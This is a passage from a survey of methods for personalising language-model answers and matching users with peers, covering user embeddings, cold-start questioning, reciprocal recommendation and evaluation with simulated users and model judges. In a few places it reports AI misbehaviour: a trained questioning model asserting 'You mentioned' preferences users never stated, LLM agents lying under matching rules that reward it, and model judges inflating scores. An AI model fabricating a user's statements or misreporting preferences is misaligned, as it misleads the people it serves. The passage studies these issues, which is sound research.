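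The two parts are trained together. The training objective rewards values of z that explain the person's choices and penalises the encoder for straying far from a common starting distribution. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each person a z that fits their recorded choices but has little to do with anyone else's. Once a new user has made a few choices, the encoder can estimate their z without retraining either part. If the range for z is still wide, the system can look for a comparison that would narrow it.

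Users' choices show which answer they preferred but not by how much, so the model may learn rewards from −1 to 1 for one user and from −50 to 50 for another. A language model trained on both would mostly learn from the second user's rewards. Poddar and colleagues prevent this by limiting the rewards to a common range. They report that VPL predicted rewards 10% to 25% better than existing methods on language tasks with conflicting preferences.

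*PAL* (2024) describes each user as a mix of a few prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences that the model learns from the data. Each user has a weight for every prototype, and the weights sum to one. If the prototypes were a learner and a practitioner, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an "ideal point" 70% of the way from the practitioner to the learner. This user is between the two types, whereas the earlier calculation assumes that everyone belongs to one type and would treat 0.7 as the probability that the user is a learner. In one version of *PAL* the prototypes are fixed, and in another they change with the request.

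The implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) scores an answer by converting it into a list of numbers of the same length as the ideal point, multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A higher total means a better match. Because all users share the prototypes, a new user's choices only have to determine a few weights.

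These reward models score answers, and a developer still has to train or steer a language model with the scores. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, train the user embeddings and the language model together. Their method, P-RLHF, places an embedding in front of the request, where it takes up the space of ten tokens. For a known user, the embedding is

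shared part + this user's own part

The shared part covers preferences most people have in common. Some of the training uses only this part, so the model can also answer people it has no data on. In another version, the embedding is a weighted mixture of cluster centres, much like *PAL*'s prototypes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues first tested P-RLHF on summaries, with ten simulated annotators. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The researchers count the empty summaries as correct, because a user who always prefers shorter text should logically like no text best. The model separated the two groups from their choices alone, but the result also shows that a simple record of someone's preferences can lead to an answer no real person would want.

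P-RLHF was also trained on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o judged the answers while playing each user. P-RLHF's versions won 62% to 66% of comparisons with an ordinary model that had the same written information about the users. But there were only 76 comparisons, and ties counted as wins for both sides. The best clustered version won 50 comparisons, and the individual version won 49. Half of the 20 users in the test were new to the model, so they had only the shared embedding, which can't reflect their own choices.

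### Sharing parts of a model

A developer can also give each user a personal adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on their history. With many users, the training time and storage add up. For one task, predicting product ratings, an adapter took about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor and 17 megabytes to store. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reduces both by assembling a new user's adapter from parts of other people's.

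One method sorts users into 50 clusters by their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each, assuming that this person has agreed to share it. It then cuts the adapters into pieces, one for each place where an adapter changes the language model. Each piece gets a gate, a list of numbers that indicates what kind of input the piece suits. For a new user, the system runs their history through the model and compares the model's activations with the gates. At each place, it blends the pieces that match best. The system does no training for the new user and stores only which pieces it chose and their weights.

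On three LaMP classification tasks, the assembled adapters achieved on average 99.28% of the performance of individually trained ones, with 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation. The gap varied by task. Without any added text from the user's history, the assembled adapters predicted product ratings as well as individual adapters did, but they predicted film tags correctly only 41.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for individual adapters.

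Both *Personalized Pieces* and CFRAG need documents from the new user to find a match, so they help when someone has a short history but not when someone has none.

### Predicting preferences the system never asked about

A system with no history can ask a few questions and infer the rest, as in the statistics example. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with many features at once, using a system called CAPE.

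CAPE first learns from the complete profiles of earlier users. A profile gives each feature of an answer a value from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or records that the user doesn't mind. For each of 15 features, CAPE fits an equation that predicts its value from the other 14. The equation has two inputs for each of those 14, one for whether the user's preference is known and one for what it is. Including a constant, each equation has 29 weights. About 400 features appear across all the tasks, so CAPE has roughly 12,000 parameters. Each equation also gives the uncertainty of its prediction.

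When a new user arrives, CAPE asks about one feature, adds the reply to the inputs and recalculates its predictions for all the others. It repeats this until it has asked five questions. The language model GPT-4.1 then writes the answer from the complete profile, including the ten or so preferences that CAPE only inferred. Nothing needs retraining for the new user.

The researchers also tried a version with a fixed number of user types. Like the statistics example, it starts with a probability for each type and multiplies it by how likely that type was to give the user's reply. The equations did better in every domain.

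CAPE can choose its next question by asking about the feature it is least sure of, or about the feature that should reveal the most about the user as a whole. These two rules can lead to different questions. In the statistics example, the system is less sure about worked examples (50%) than about definitions (60%), so under the first rule it asks about examples. Under the second rule it asks about definitions, because a reply about them provides slightly more information about the user's type (0.30 bits compared with 0.28).

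In one of the paper's examples, the task is to explain why someone might walk to work. CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. One strongly does, and CAPE asks that user about humour next. The other strongly doesn't, and CAPE asks that user about formal definitions, because earlier users who disliked a casual tone tended to want them. CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences in five questions.

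### How much the questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE in four domains from the *PrefDisco* benchmark, with 100 problems per domain and 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE learned from 80% of the problems, and they tested it on the rest. Users cared about only two to four features on average. In the table, 0 is the score of an answer written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written from the user's true profile. The reinforcement learning system was an 8-billion-parameter model trained by trial and error to ask questions.

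| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning, and the paper emphasises this comparison. A system that asked no questions and gave everyone the average profile scored 75.5%, beating reinforcement learning in three of the four domains. Most of CAPE's score therefore came from information about what people usually want for the task. Its five questions added about 5 points, roughly a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%.

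In two domains, the reinforcement learning system needed more than 15 questions to match CAPE's result after one, largely because CAPE had the same starting advantage. After five questions, the system still did worse than the average profile in both domains, so CAPE could have beaten it at that point without asking anything.

The choice of questions made little difference. On the judge's five-point scale, random questions scored within 0.01 of the best selection rule in every domain. On the other measure, five chosen questions did as well as six random ones. The connections between preferences mattered much more. Without them, CAPE stayed close to the average profile however many questions it asked.

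Bose and colleagues attribute the weakness of reinforcement learning to its limited feedback. The model receives only one score at the end of each conversation, although 20 features allow more than 1.8 million sequences of five questions. CAPE instead learns from a separate value for every feature. In mathematics, the reinforcement learning system ended up asking every user the same questions. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that a fairer test would give the reinforcement learning system CAPE's equations and reward it after each question.

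The simulated users in the main comparison replied briefly and volunteered nothing. The researchers chose this setting partly because, when a more cooperative user added a sentence or two to each reply, the trained system began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never mentioned. A person would probably have questioned this, but the simulated user tried to answer, so training never corrected the habit. In one conversation, four of the five replies contained no useful information, and the system missed both of the user's real preferences.

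CAPE also depends on simulation. Its equations describe how preferences go together among simulated people, and real people may be less predictable. It needs complete profiles to learn from, and to collect them, a developer would have to ask some real users about every feature, far more questions than CAPE asks later.

### When there are no earlier users

A new product has no earlier users, but a language model has learned a good deal about people in general from its training text. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) use this knowledge as a starting point. For a Swiss traveller choosing between a train, a car and a high-speed underground line, they ask the model how much the traveller would pay to save an hour. The reply, in francs, gives the weight of travel time relative to cost in a formula that predicts choices. They then use Bayes' rule to update the weights from the traveller's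 real choices.

Asking the model for an amount of money matters because it can plausibly estimate what an hour is worth, whereas the formula's weights have no natural unit. Where prices aren't available, the researchers ask for a rating from −100 to 100.

They used Qwen3-32B as the language model and tested the method on 100 people from each of seven datasets of real people's choices. They compared it with a statistical model fitted to the choices of everyone else in the same dataset, about 280 to 1,200 people. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a person's choices before it had data on any of that person's choices.

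| Choice | No prior knowledge | Language model, told the task | Language model, also told about the person | Past users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric cars | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
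| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

Past users were a better source of prior knowledge than the language model every time. Using the language model still worked better than having no prior knowledge, but the first column makes its lead in the two travel datasets look too large. The formula with no prior knowledge was right less often there than random guessing, which would have been right 35% and 25% of the time.

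Arcanjo and colleagues also calculate how many people a developer would have to survey to match the language model. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the number is between about 6 and 40. Measured by accuracy, it is at most about 6 in every dataset except beer, where it is about 65. The language model's advantage fades as the system observes the user. In three datasets, a single choice was enough to eliminate its advantage in accuracy over starting with no prior knowledge.

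A developer could therefore use a language model's estimates for the first few dozen users and then replace them with data from those users. The estimates need wide ranges. When the researchers asked the model for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the system learned from new choices at a reasonable speed.

### When borrowing fails

Data from similar users serve minorities worst, and an improving average can hide this. If learners made up 90% of the statistics assistant's users instead of half, even a user who says no to worked examples would have a 69% chance of being a learner and a 72% chance of wanting definitions. The system would therefore give definitions to everyone.

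| | Half are learners | 90% are learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for all users | 32% | 16% |
| Wrong for learners | 26% | 10% |
| Wrong for practitioners | 38% | 70% |

The overall error halves while the error for practitioners nearly doubles. Li, Zhou and colleagues prove that in ordinary pooled training, predictions similarly move further from the minority's preferences as the majority grows. A developer should therefore measure errors for each group and ask about features that distinguish the smaller groups. People with very unusual preferences may have no similar users. The test of CAPE doesn't cover them, because it leaves out features that fewer than three users cared about.

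Similarity also depends on the task. A statistician and a student may want quite different explanations of regression but the same explanation of a rental contract, so it would be a mistake to match the statistician with other statisticians when she asks about the contract. Xie and colleagues observe that people can share preferences temporarily because they have the same purpose, such as seeking support from a therapy chatbot. CAPE partly avoids such mismatches by treating every task as a new cold start, but a permanent user embedding doesn't distinguish between tasks unless the rest of the model does.

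The most troubling errors come from judging people by their social group. A system that learns that older users tend to want simpler explanations may simplify its answer for a retired engineer, which could be insulting and unhelpful to him even if the pattern is accurate on average. In *Agentic-Priors*, giving the language model information about the person, such as age, gender and income, lowered its accuracy in four of the seven datasets. The information helped most with London travel and beer, where it included whether people had a driving licence and what beer they usually bought. These facts may have been more useful because they affect a choice more directly than age or gender, although the researchers didn't test them separately.

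Bose and colleagues warn that connections learned from a population can contain social biases. They recommend telling users when an answer relies on inference and letting them correct it. This requires the profile to keep inferred preferences separate from stated ones. After a user says yes to worked examples, the profile might add the entry "Probably wants definitions (78%). Inferred from similar users, not confirmed." If the user then asks the assistant to stop defining terms, that request should replace the inference, however many similar users wanted definitions.

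## Introducing users to actual peers

When a system guesses wrongly from similar users' data, the user gets a worse answer and can ask for a better one. Introducing the user to a real peer involves a second person, who must also agree to it and can also be harmed by it. Someone who recovered from a back injury last year may not want to discuss it with strangers, or may agree once and then get more requests than they can handle. The user they meet may be rude, or too unwell for a fellow patient to help.

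### When both people have to agree

Researchers call this problem reciprocal recommendation. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) defines a recommendation as a failure if either side disagrees with the match. RECON, the first system to use this idea in online dating, scored the mutual compatibility of pairs of users and recommended matches with high scores.

Suppose the patient with back pain wants to talk to someone who has had the same injury. The system finds Maria, who recovered last year, and Tom, who hurt his back a month ago and also wants someone to talk to.

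| Candidate | Patient would accept | Candidate would accept | Both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Tom | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Ranking by the patient's taste puts Maria first. But if the two people's decisions are independent, a mutual match is slightly more likely with Tom.

The independence assumption matters because people often like each other for the same reason, such as a shared hobby that the system doesn't know about. If Maria would accept in 40% of the cases where the patient would, the chance of a match with her is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which makes her the more likely match. The calculation also treats the two conversations as equally useful. If talking to Maria would do the patient at least 12% more good, she is the better choice for him even if their decisions are independent.

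*Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015) estimates the probabilities from the details people enter when they register and the record of who has written to whom. It compares users both by their interests and by their attractiveness to others.

A system also has to consider everyone else who is looking for a match. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) points out that popular users tend to be recommended very frequently. If Maria were the most sympathetic former patient in the system, every newcomer might be sent to her. The system has to limit how many people she sees and spread the remaining requests among other candidates.

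### Early matchmaking agents

Software agents were making such matches, at least in simulation, in the 1990s. *Yenta* (Foner, 1997) aimed to help people who read online discussions but never post, which leaves others unaware of their interests. Each user runs a personal agent in the background for hours or weeks. The agent reads the user's email and newsgroup articles, turns each document into a list of keywords, giving rare words more weight, and sorts similar documents into interests. Someone who reads about dogs and cars can therefore belong to a group for each.

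The agent then compares these interests with those of other agents. Each agent keeps a record of a few others it has recently contacted and refers newcomers to them, much as people find an expert by word of mouth. No central server has to hold everyone's mail. Foner tested parts of the design in simulations with up to 1,000 agents.

Similarity in Yenta is symmetric, so if one user's interest matches another's at 0.74, the reverse is also 0.74. Willingness to meet isn't always mutual, as the patient and Maria show. Foner left the question of willingness to the introduction, in which the agents would gradually reveal equal amounts of information about both users.

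### Asking before revealing

A system built on a language model could go through similar steps. It first asks what the user wants from a peer, since "someone to talk to" might mean sympathy, practical tips or a companion for daily walks. It then searches among people who have agreed to be found, leaves out those who have reached their limit, and estimates how interested the user and each candidate would be in each other. Before revealing anyone's identity, it gives each person a short description of the other and asks whether they would like to talk. If both agree, it introduces them and later asks each separately how it went.

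Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes something close to this. AI helpers would look for promising contacts in the background, interview users about the points they are least sure of, and reveal only enough about a candidate to show whether the match is worth exploring. But even a short description can identify someone, such as the only dentist in town who has had back surgery. Forethought also describes a wider, unresolved dilemma. Companies and governments can use information about what people want for surveillance if many parties can see it, but criminals can use the service to find each other if nobody can.

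The order of the requests determines who risks being turned down. Suppose the system asks the patient about Maria first and then passes on her answer. He would say yes and be refused 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). If it asks Maria first, she would say yes and be refused 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). It is better to ask both privately and report only mutual agreement. If the patient hears nothing, he might still guess that Maria declined, but he can't be sure as long as the system is considering several candidates and doesn't tell him when it has asked them.

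A matching service has to get people's consent before it includes them in a search. *Futuring Social Assemblages* (2026) warns that people drawn into contact through someone else's AI have less control over it, such as those who receive an email without knowing that an AI wrote it. If the system found Maria by reading the patient's messages, she would be in a similar position before anyone had asked her anything. Gornishka, Rudinac and Worring (2019), in *Interactive Search and Exploration in Online Discussion Forums Using Multimodal Embeddings*, describe a tool that finds people without their consent. An analyst studying extremism marks a few users of interest, and the tool highlights others who post similar material. That may be justified in an investigation, but a matching service that searched this way would be monitoring people who never signed up.

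### Questions that improve the match

Before making an introduction, the system can ask more questions to reduce its uncertainty, and some of the most useful may be questions for the candidates. Suppose it can introduce the patient to only one person, can ask one question first, and will get a reliable reply. Without asking a question, it would choose Tom, who has a 0.20 chance of being a match.

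| Question | Uncertainty about the reply | Chance of a match after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Would the patient talk to Maria? | 0.97 bits | 0.26 |
| Would the patient talk to Tom? | 0.97 bits | 0.31 |
| Would Maria talk to the patient? | 0.88 bits | 0.32 |
| Would Tom talk to the patient? | 1.00 bit | 0.29 |

Maria says yes with probability 0.3, and if she does, there is a 0.6 chance that the patient agrees too. If she says no, the system falls back on Tom, so the total is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.32. Her reply is the most useful of the four, even though it is the easiest to predict. A system that asked the person whose reply it was least sure of would ask Tom instead.

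*Active Learning for Matching Problems* (Charlin, Zemel and Boutilier, 2012) studies the same difficulty with hundreds of people at once. In active learning, a program chooses which data to request next, usually by asking about the most uncertain rating. It could instead calculate each question's exact value of information, but this is slow because it would have to redo its predictions and the whole matching for every possible reply.

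The researchers found a quicker approximation. Their program predicts a range of plausible values for every missing rating. It draws one value from each range and finds the best overall assignment within everyone's limits. It does this 50 times. If a pair appears in 30 of the 50 assignments, its probability of being matched is 0.6. The program then multiplies each pair's probability by its predicted rating and asks about the pair with the highest result. Another version asks about the pair whose place in the assignment is most uncertain.

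They tested these methods on recorded ratings, matching jokes to 300 people, 1,251 conference papers to 48 senior reviewers, and members of a dating site to 250 users. Both methods beat random questions on all three datasets, whereas asking about the most uncertain ratings did so only occasionally. The researchers found no correlation between how accurately a method predicted ratings and how good its matches were, so a developer who measured only prediction accuracy could choose the wrong method.

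The dating test counted only one side's preferences, so the people assigned to each user had no say. Users also have to see a person's profile to rate them, which conflicts with asking for consent before revealing anything. Charlin and colleagues suggest asking about categories or features instead. In peer matching, this also protects the candidates, because a question like "Would you rather talk to someone who has recovered or someone who is going through it now?" doesn't identify anyone.

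### Language models in matching markets

Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, simulated a Chinese marriage market with 50 men and 50 women. Each agent had an age, income, education, family background, housing status and appearance. When an agent met a few candidates at random, a language model scored how much it would like each of them. A small statistical model then estimated who was likely to accept, using only that agent's own past proposals. The agent proposed to the candidate with the highest

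(improvement on the current partner) × (estimated chance of acceptance)

where the estimate included a bonus for candidates it knew little about. This is the same kind of product as in the patient's example, with strength of liking in place of his probability of accepting. New couples could still break up for a better offer until they became permanent, which had a 5% chance of happening in each period.

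The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones and with the Gale–Shapley algorithm. In that algorithm, people on one side propose in order of preference, and each person on the other side keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest. The result is stable, meaning that it has no blocking pairs (two people who would both rather have each other than the partners they got). Mutual welfare is the average of the scores that partners give each other.

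| Method | Mutual welfare | Blocking pairs | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale–Shapley | 54.87 | 0 | 873 |
| Random choice among liked candidates | 55.24 | 38.0 | 13,782 |
| Most liked candidate | 55.92 | 17.6 | 16,753 |
| Liking × chance of acceptance | 56.01 | 16.3 | 16,592 |

These are averages over 50 runs. Learning who would accept added only 0.09 to welfare, while results typically varied by about 0.5 between runs, so the gain could be due to chance. It was probably small because these agents face no penalty for rejection and can try someone else. Each made about 166 proposals, more than any real person would put up with. Predicting acceptance should matter more when a user will tolerate only one or two introductions.

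Better predictions can also only help so much, because the other person can still refuse. In another test, Fan and colleagues gave one man at a time information about acceptance from earlier simulations. Of the 50 men, 11 ended up with a partner they liked more, 13 with one they liked less, and 26 saw no change.

The paper also proves that a match welcomed by both people can make others worse off. For example, in each of two couples, one partner might value the relationship at 0.60 and the other at 0.99. If the two less satisfied partners leave for each other, and each values the new relationship at 0.65, they each gain 0.05, while the people they left each lose a relationship they valued at 0.99. Maria could cause similar harm by replacing a patient who relies on her with one she finds slightly more interesting, so a service should ask about existing commitments before it suggests new ones.

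*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies agents that act for someone else. Five agents on one side had to match with five on the other, representing job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. The agents either negotiated in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds or sent rankings to a central matching procedure. The researchers ran 100 trials of each setting with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

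Matching agents centrally with deferred acceptance, the Gale–Shapley procedure, produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents instead negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the rate never exceeded 60%. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in 3 of 30 settings they did about as well as the central procedure. Deferred acceptance gives the proposing side no reason to lie about its preferences. In settings comparable to an earlier experiment with people, the agents reported their preferences truthfully 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. Under a different procedure that rewards lying, the agents often lied. A service that lets personal agents search for peers should therefore choose its matching rules carefully, and probably shouldn't leave the agents to bargain among themselves.

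Neither study shows that an agent represents its user's preferences accurately. Hoshino and colleagues assigned the preferences and told every agent what everyone else wanted. Fan and colleagues compared their agents' preferences with the results of a survey experiment on partner choice in China, but they had written those results into the agents' instructions, so the agreement shows mainly that the language models followed instructions.

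In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), two agents with written personas go on a simulated speed date, and another model then rates their compatibility from 0 to 10. The single score doesn't show which of the two would refuse. The simulated date also depends on how well the agents represent their owners, and *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) distinguishes talking as the owner would from judging other people as the owner would. An agent might chat convincingly as the patient and still like someone he would find tiresome.

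Simulated participants also can't show what happens after an introduction, because they don't feel embarrassed, get harassed or realize a year later that a stranger's advice kept them going. Peer support groups, professional networks and dating services could gather this evidence by following the people they introduce, including those who were approached and declined. Tomita and colleagues at the company CyberAgent said in 2022 that their deployment on a real dating platform was ongoing. Even there, the number of matches or messages would show that people agreed to talk, but not whether talking helped them.

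### Similar people or different ones

Yenta matches people by similarity, which suits some of Foner's examples, such as two doctors who are researching similar cases without knowing that they are reading the same literature. But Foner also wanted to help people find experts, who share the user's subject and know far more about it. The other reciprocal problems that Tomita and colleagues mention, such as job recommendation and peer learning, also depend on one person having what the other lacks.

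It is therefore more useful to ask in which respects two people should be alike. Tom is at the same stage as the patient and can sympathise, but Maria, unlike Tom, knows how the injury turns out. In the first table, the system preferred Tom because he was more willing. If people in the same situation tend to say yes, a system that learns only from acceptances would keep favouring people like him. But similarity didn't always help acceptance in Fan and colleagues' simulation, where a larger age gap and a shared family background both predicted rejection.

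Matching users by opinion carries a greater risk. Gornishka and colleagues observe that online forums give people with shared views a feeling of belonging. A patient whose friends don't take his pain seriously might benefit a great deal from that. But one of the forums they analysed was Stormfront, a white supremacist site, and a group can give its members a sense of belonging even if its views are false or harmful. If the system matched the patient with others who believe in bed rest, they might get on well but encourage each other to stay in bed.

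Neither Foner nor Gornishka and colleagues measured how being matched changed anyone's views, so this danger is plausible but not demonstrated. It is easy to avoid in the patient's case. The system can match him by injury, language and free time, and ignore his opinions about treatment. It can also tell him that one candidate has recovered and the other is still in pain, and let him choose which one to talk to.

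## Testing whether real users are better served

Researchers have tested most of the methods described so far on simulated users, often with another language model judging the answers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used language models as judges, and only two included studies with real users.

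Testing with simulated users is cheap, and their preferences are known. In these tests, one model responds to a second model that imitates a person, and a third model scores the responses. A high score doesn't establish that a real person would be satisfied, because both the imitation and the scoring can be wrong.

### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users are easier to serve than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks in which a user asks an agent for help. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another, and were rarely frustrated or ambiguous. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

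An assistant trained on simulated users can improve in simulation without becoming more helpful to real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, which is the usual method. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models. The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. Each person took at least five turns and picked the better reply at each one.

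| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on human messages | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The middle columns show scores out of 100 from model judges. Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it was tested with that same simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained with. That would have identified the best of the three assistants, but it would also have shown a 12-point gain that people didn't notice for the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

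Using a larger model to play the user didn't produce a better assistant, but enlarging the simulator trained on human messages did. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make simulators more lifelike by training them on written criticism, but their evidence is benchmark scores. The study with people covered only writing tasks and small models, and it tested general helpfulness, not personalisation.

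Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation directly by inviting back 530 of the 1,500 people whose preferences make up the PRISM dataset, two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The four were an unmodified Llama model, a model given a prompt describing the participant, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and a model using P-RLHF, the method with a learned embedding for each user.

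Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the model with personal embeddings did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. Most of its gain over the unmodified model therefore came from training on a diverse group of people, which a comparison with the unmodified model alone would not have shown. The individual data may have helped little because they were two years old, and some participants had probably changed their minds.

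The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the four models much as people did, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own earlier judgements did. It also chose different topics, and an answer's position on the screen affected its judgements more than it affected people's. Simulated users may therefore help a developer choose between models for a whole population, but they are a poor test of whether a particular person got what they wanted. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a smaller study with 30 people, also found signs of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's judgements.

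### What model judges get wrong

A judge can mistake an answer that sounds personal for one that suits the user. *APM* (2026) instructed a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. This raised the model's personalisation score by 369% when the judge had no information about the user either. The increase fell to 120% when the judge had a written persona and to 12.5% when it had a randomly chosen list of user attributes.

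Model judges can also miss what users care about, even with plenty of information. Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, which infers a profile of a researcher's interests from papers they select, proposes ways to tailor a literature report, and then writes it. Given the profile, model judges preferred the tailored proposals to generic ones in at least 91% of comparisons. In a pilot with five computer science students, participants liked about 60% of the tailored proposals and about 60% of the generic ones.

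In the main study, 21 researchers each used MyScholarQA for 90 minutes and were satisfied with 73% of its output. Most of their complaints fell into nine types that the automated measures had missed. For example, some profiles took a point from one paper and applied it to all of the researcher's work, and some proposals would have made the report too narrow. Balepur and colleagues then asked four model judges to predict which outputs users had disliked. None did significantly better than always giving the most common verdict. The test was hard because it paired each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style, but developers most need a judge in such cases.

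Other researchers report that model judges agree closely with people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human raters in 90% of cases. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.87 between its judge and two annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the judge and the human raters favoured the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs.

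In all three studies, the human raters worked from the same written profile, guidelines or scoring criteria as the judge. High agreement shows that a model can apply a written standard much as a human outsider would, but the person described might still dislike the answer. The answer pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* were also easy to tell apart, since people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12.

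### Human judgements at three stages

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) divided personalisation into three stages to examine where it goes wrong. A model extracts facts about a user from past conversations, chooses those relevant to a new request, and uses them to write an answer. The dataset contains 550 real conversations from 50 users in WildChat, a public collection. The researchers identified users by scrambled internet addresses, so a "user" could occasionally be several people sharing a connection. Three hired annotators judged the results at every stage.

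For the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B extracted 1,983 facts about 47 of the real users and 30 synthetic ones. The paper states that "an additional 22%" of the facts from real conversations were problematic, which appears to mean 22 percentage points more than for synthetic conversations. Problematic facts include those the annotators rejected and those they were unsure about.

More than half of the problems (53.9%) were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation. Another 20.3% were claims that lacked evidence. In a further 16.1%, the model mistook the content of a task for information about the user. For example, one person asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded that they had five years of marketing experience. These results come from a single extraction model, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

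For the second stage, the annotators and five language models decided whether each fact should affect the answer to a new request. Each annotator selected about 20% of the facts, while the models selected between 40% and 60%, or two to three times as many. The paper's figure of 20–40% over-selection is the difference in percentage points.

The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so a developer who asked several models for a second opinion could become more confident in the same mistake. Annotators judged 27% of the facts chosen by the small model Qwen3-4B to be relevant before it was trained, and 61% afterwards. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, the untrained model counted the user's creativity as relevant, while the trained model treated it as irrelevant to a factual answer.

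The third stage tested the writing separately. Each of the five models wrote a generic answer and a personalised one, using only facts that most of the annotators had considered relevant. The annotators then compared the two on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), with 3 meaning no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers 3 or lower, meaning no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that personalisation made most answers worse. The average rating was 3.18, a small benefit from personalisation even though the models had the relevant facts chosen for them.

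The same models rated the answers too generously when they acted as judges.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama inflated its ratings the most but ranked the answers most like the annotators did. Gemma's average rating was closest to the annotators' average, but it was the worst at ranking. A developer therefore has to check both average ratings and rankings before trusting a model as a judge.

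Part of the inflation came from answers that explicitly mention a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open models scored these answers higher, while the annotators rated answers about the same with or without such mentions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and marked them down by 0.39 points.

### Checking facts before using them

Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to correct or remove bad facts. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful facts, which the extraction model then revised or removed. For example, it might change "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation".

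RoBERTa caught 93% of the problematic facts, but 41% of the facts it flagged were fine. These false alarms do limited harm if the extraction model can keep the fact or soften its wording. In a small test on 250 facts, checking and revising raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to above 90%. The researchers didn't test whether the revised facts led to better answers. Vague facts are easier to accept, so some of the gain may have come from making the profile less specific.

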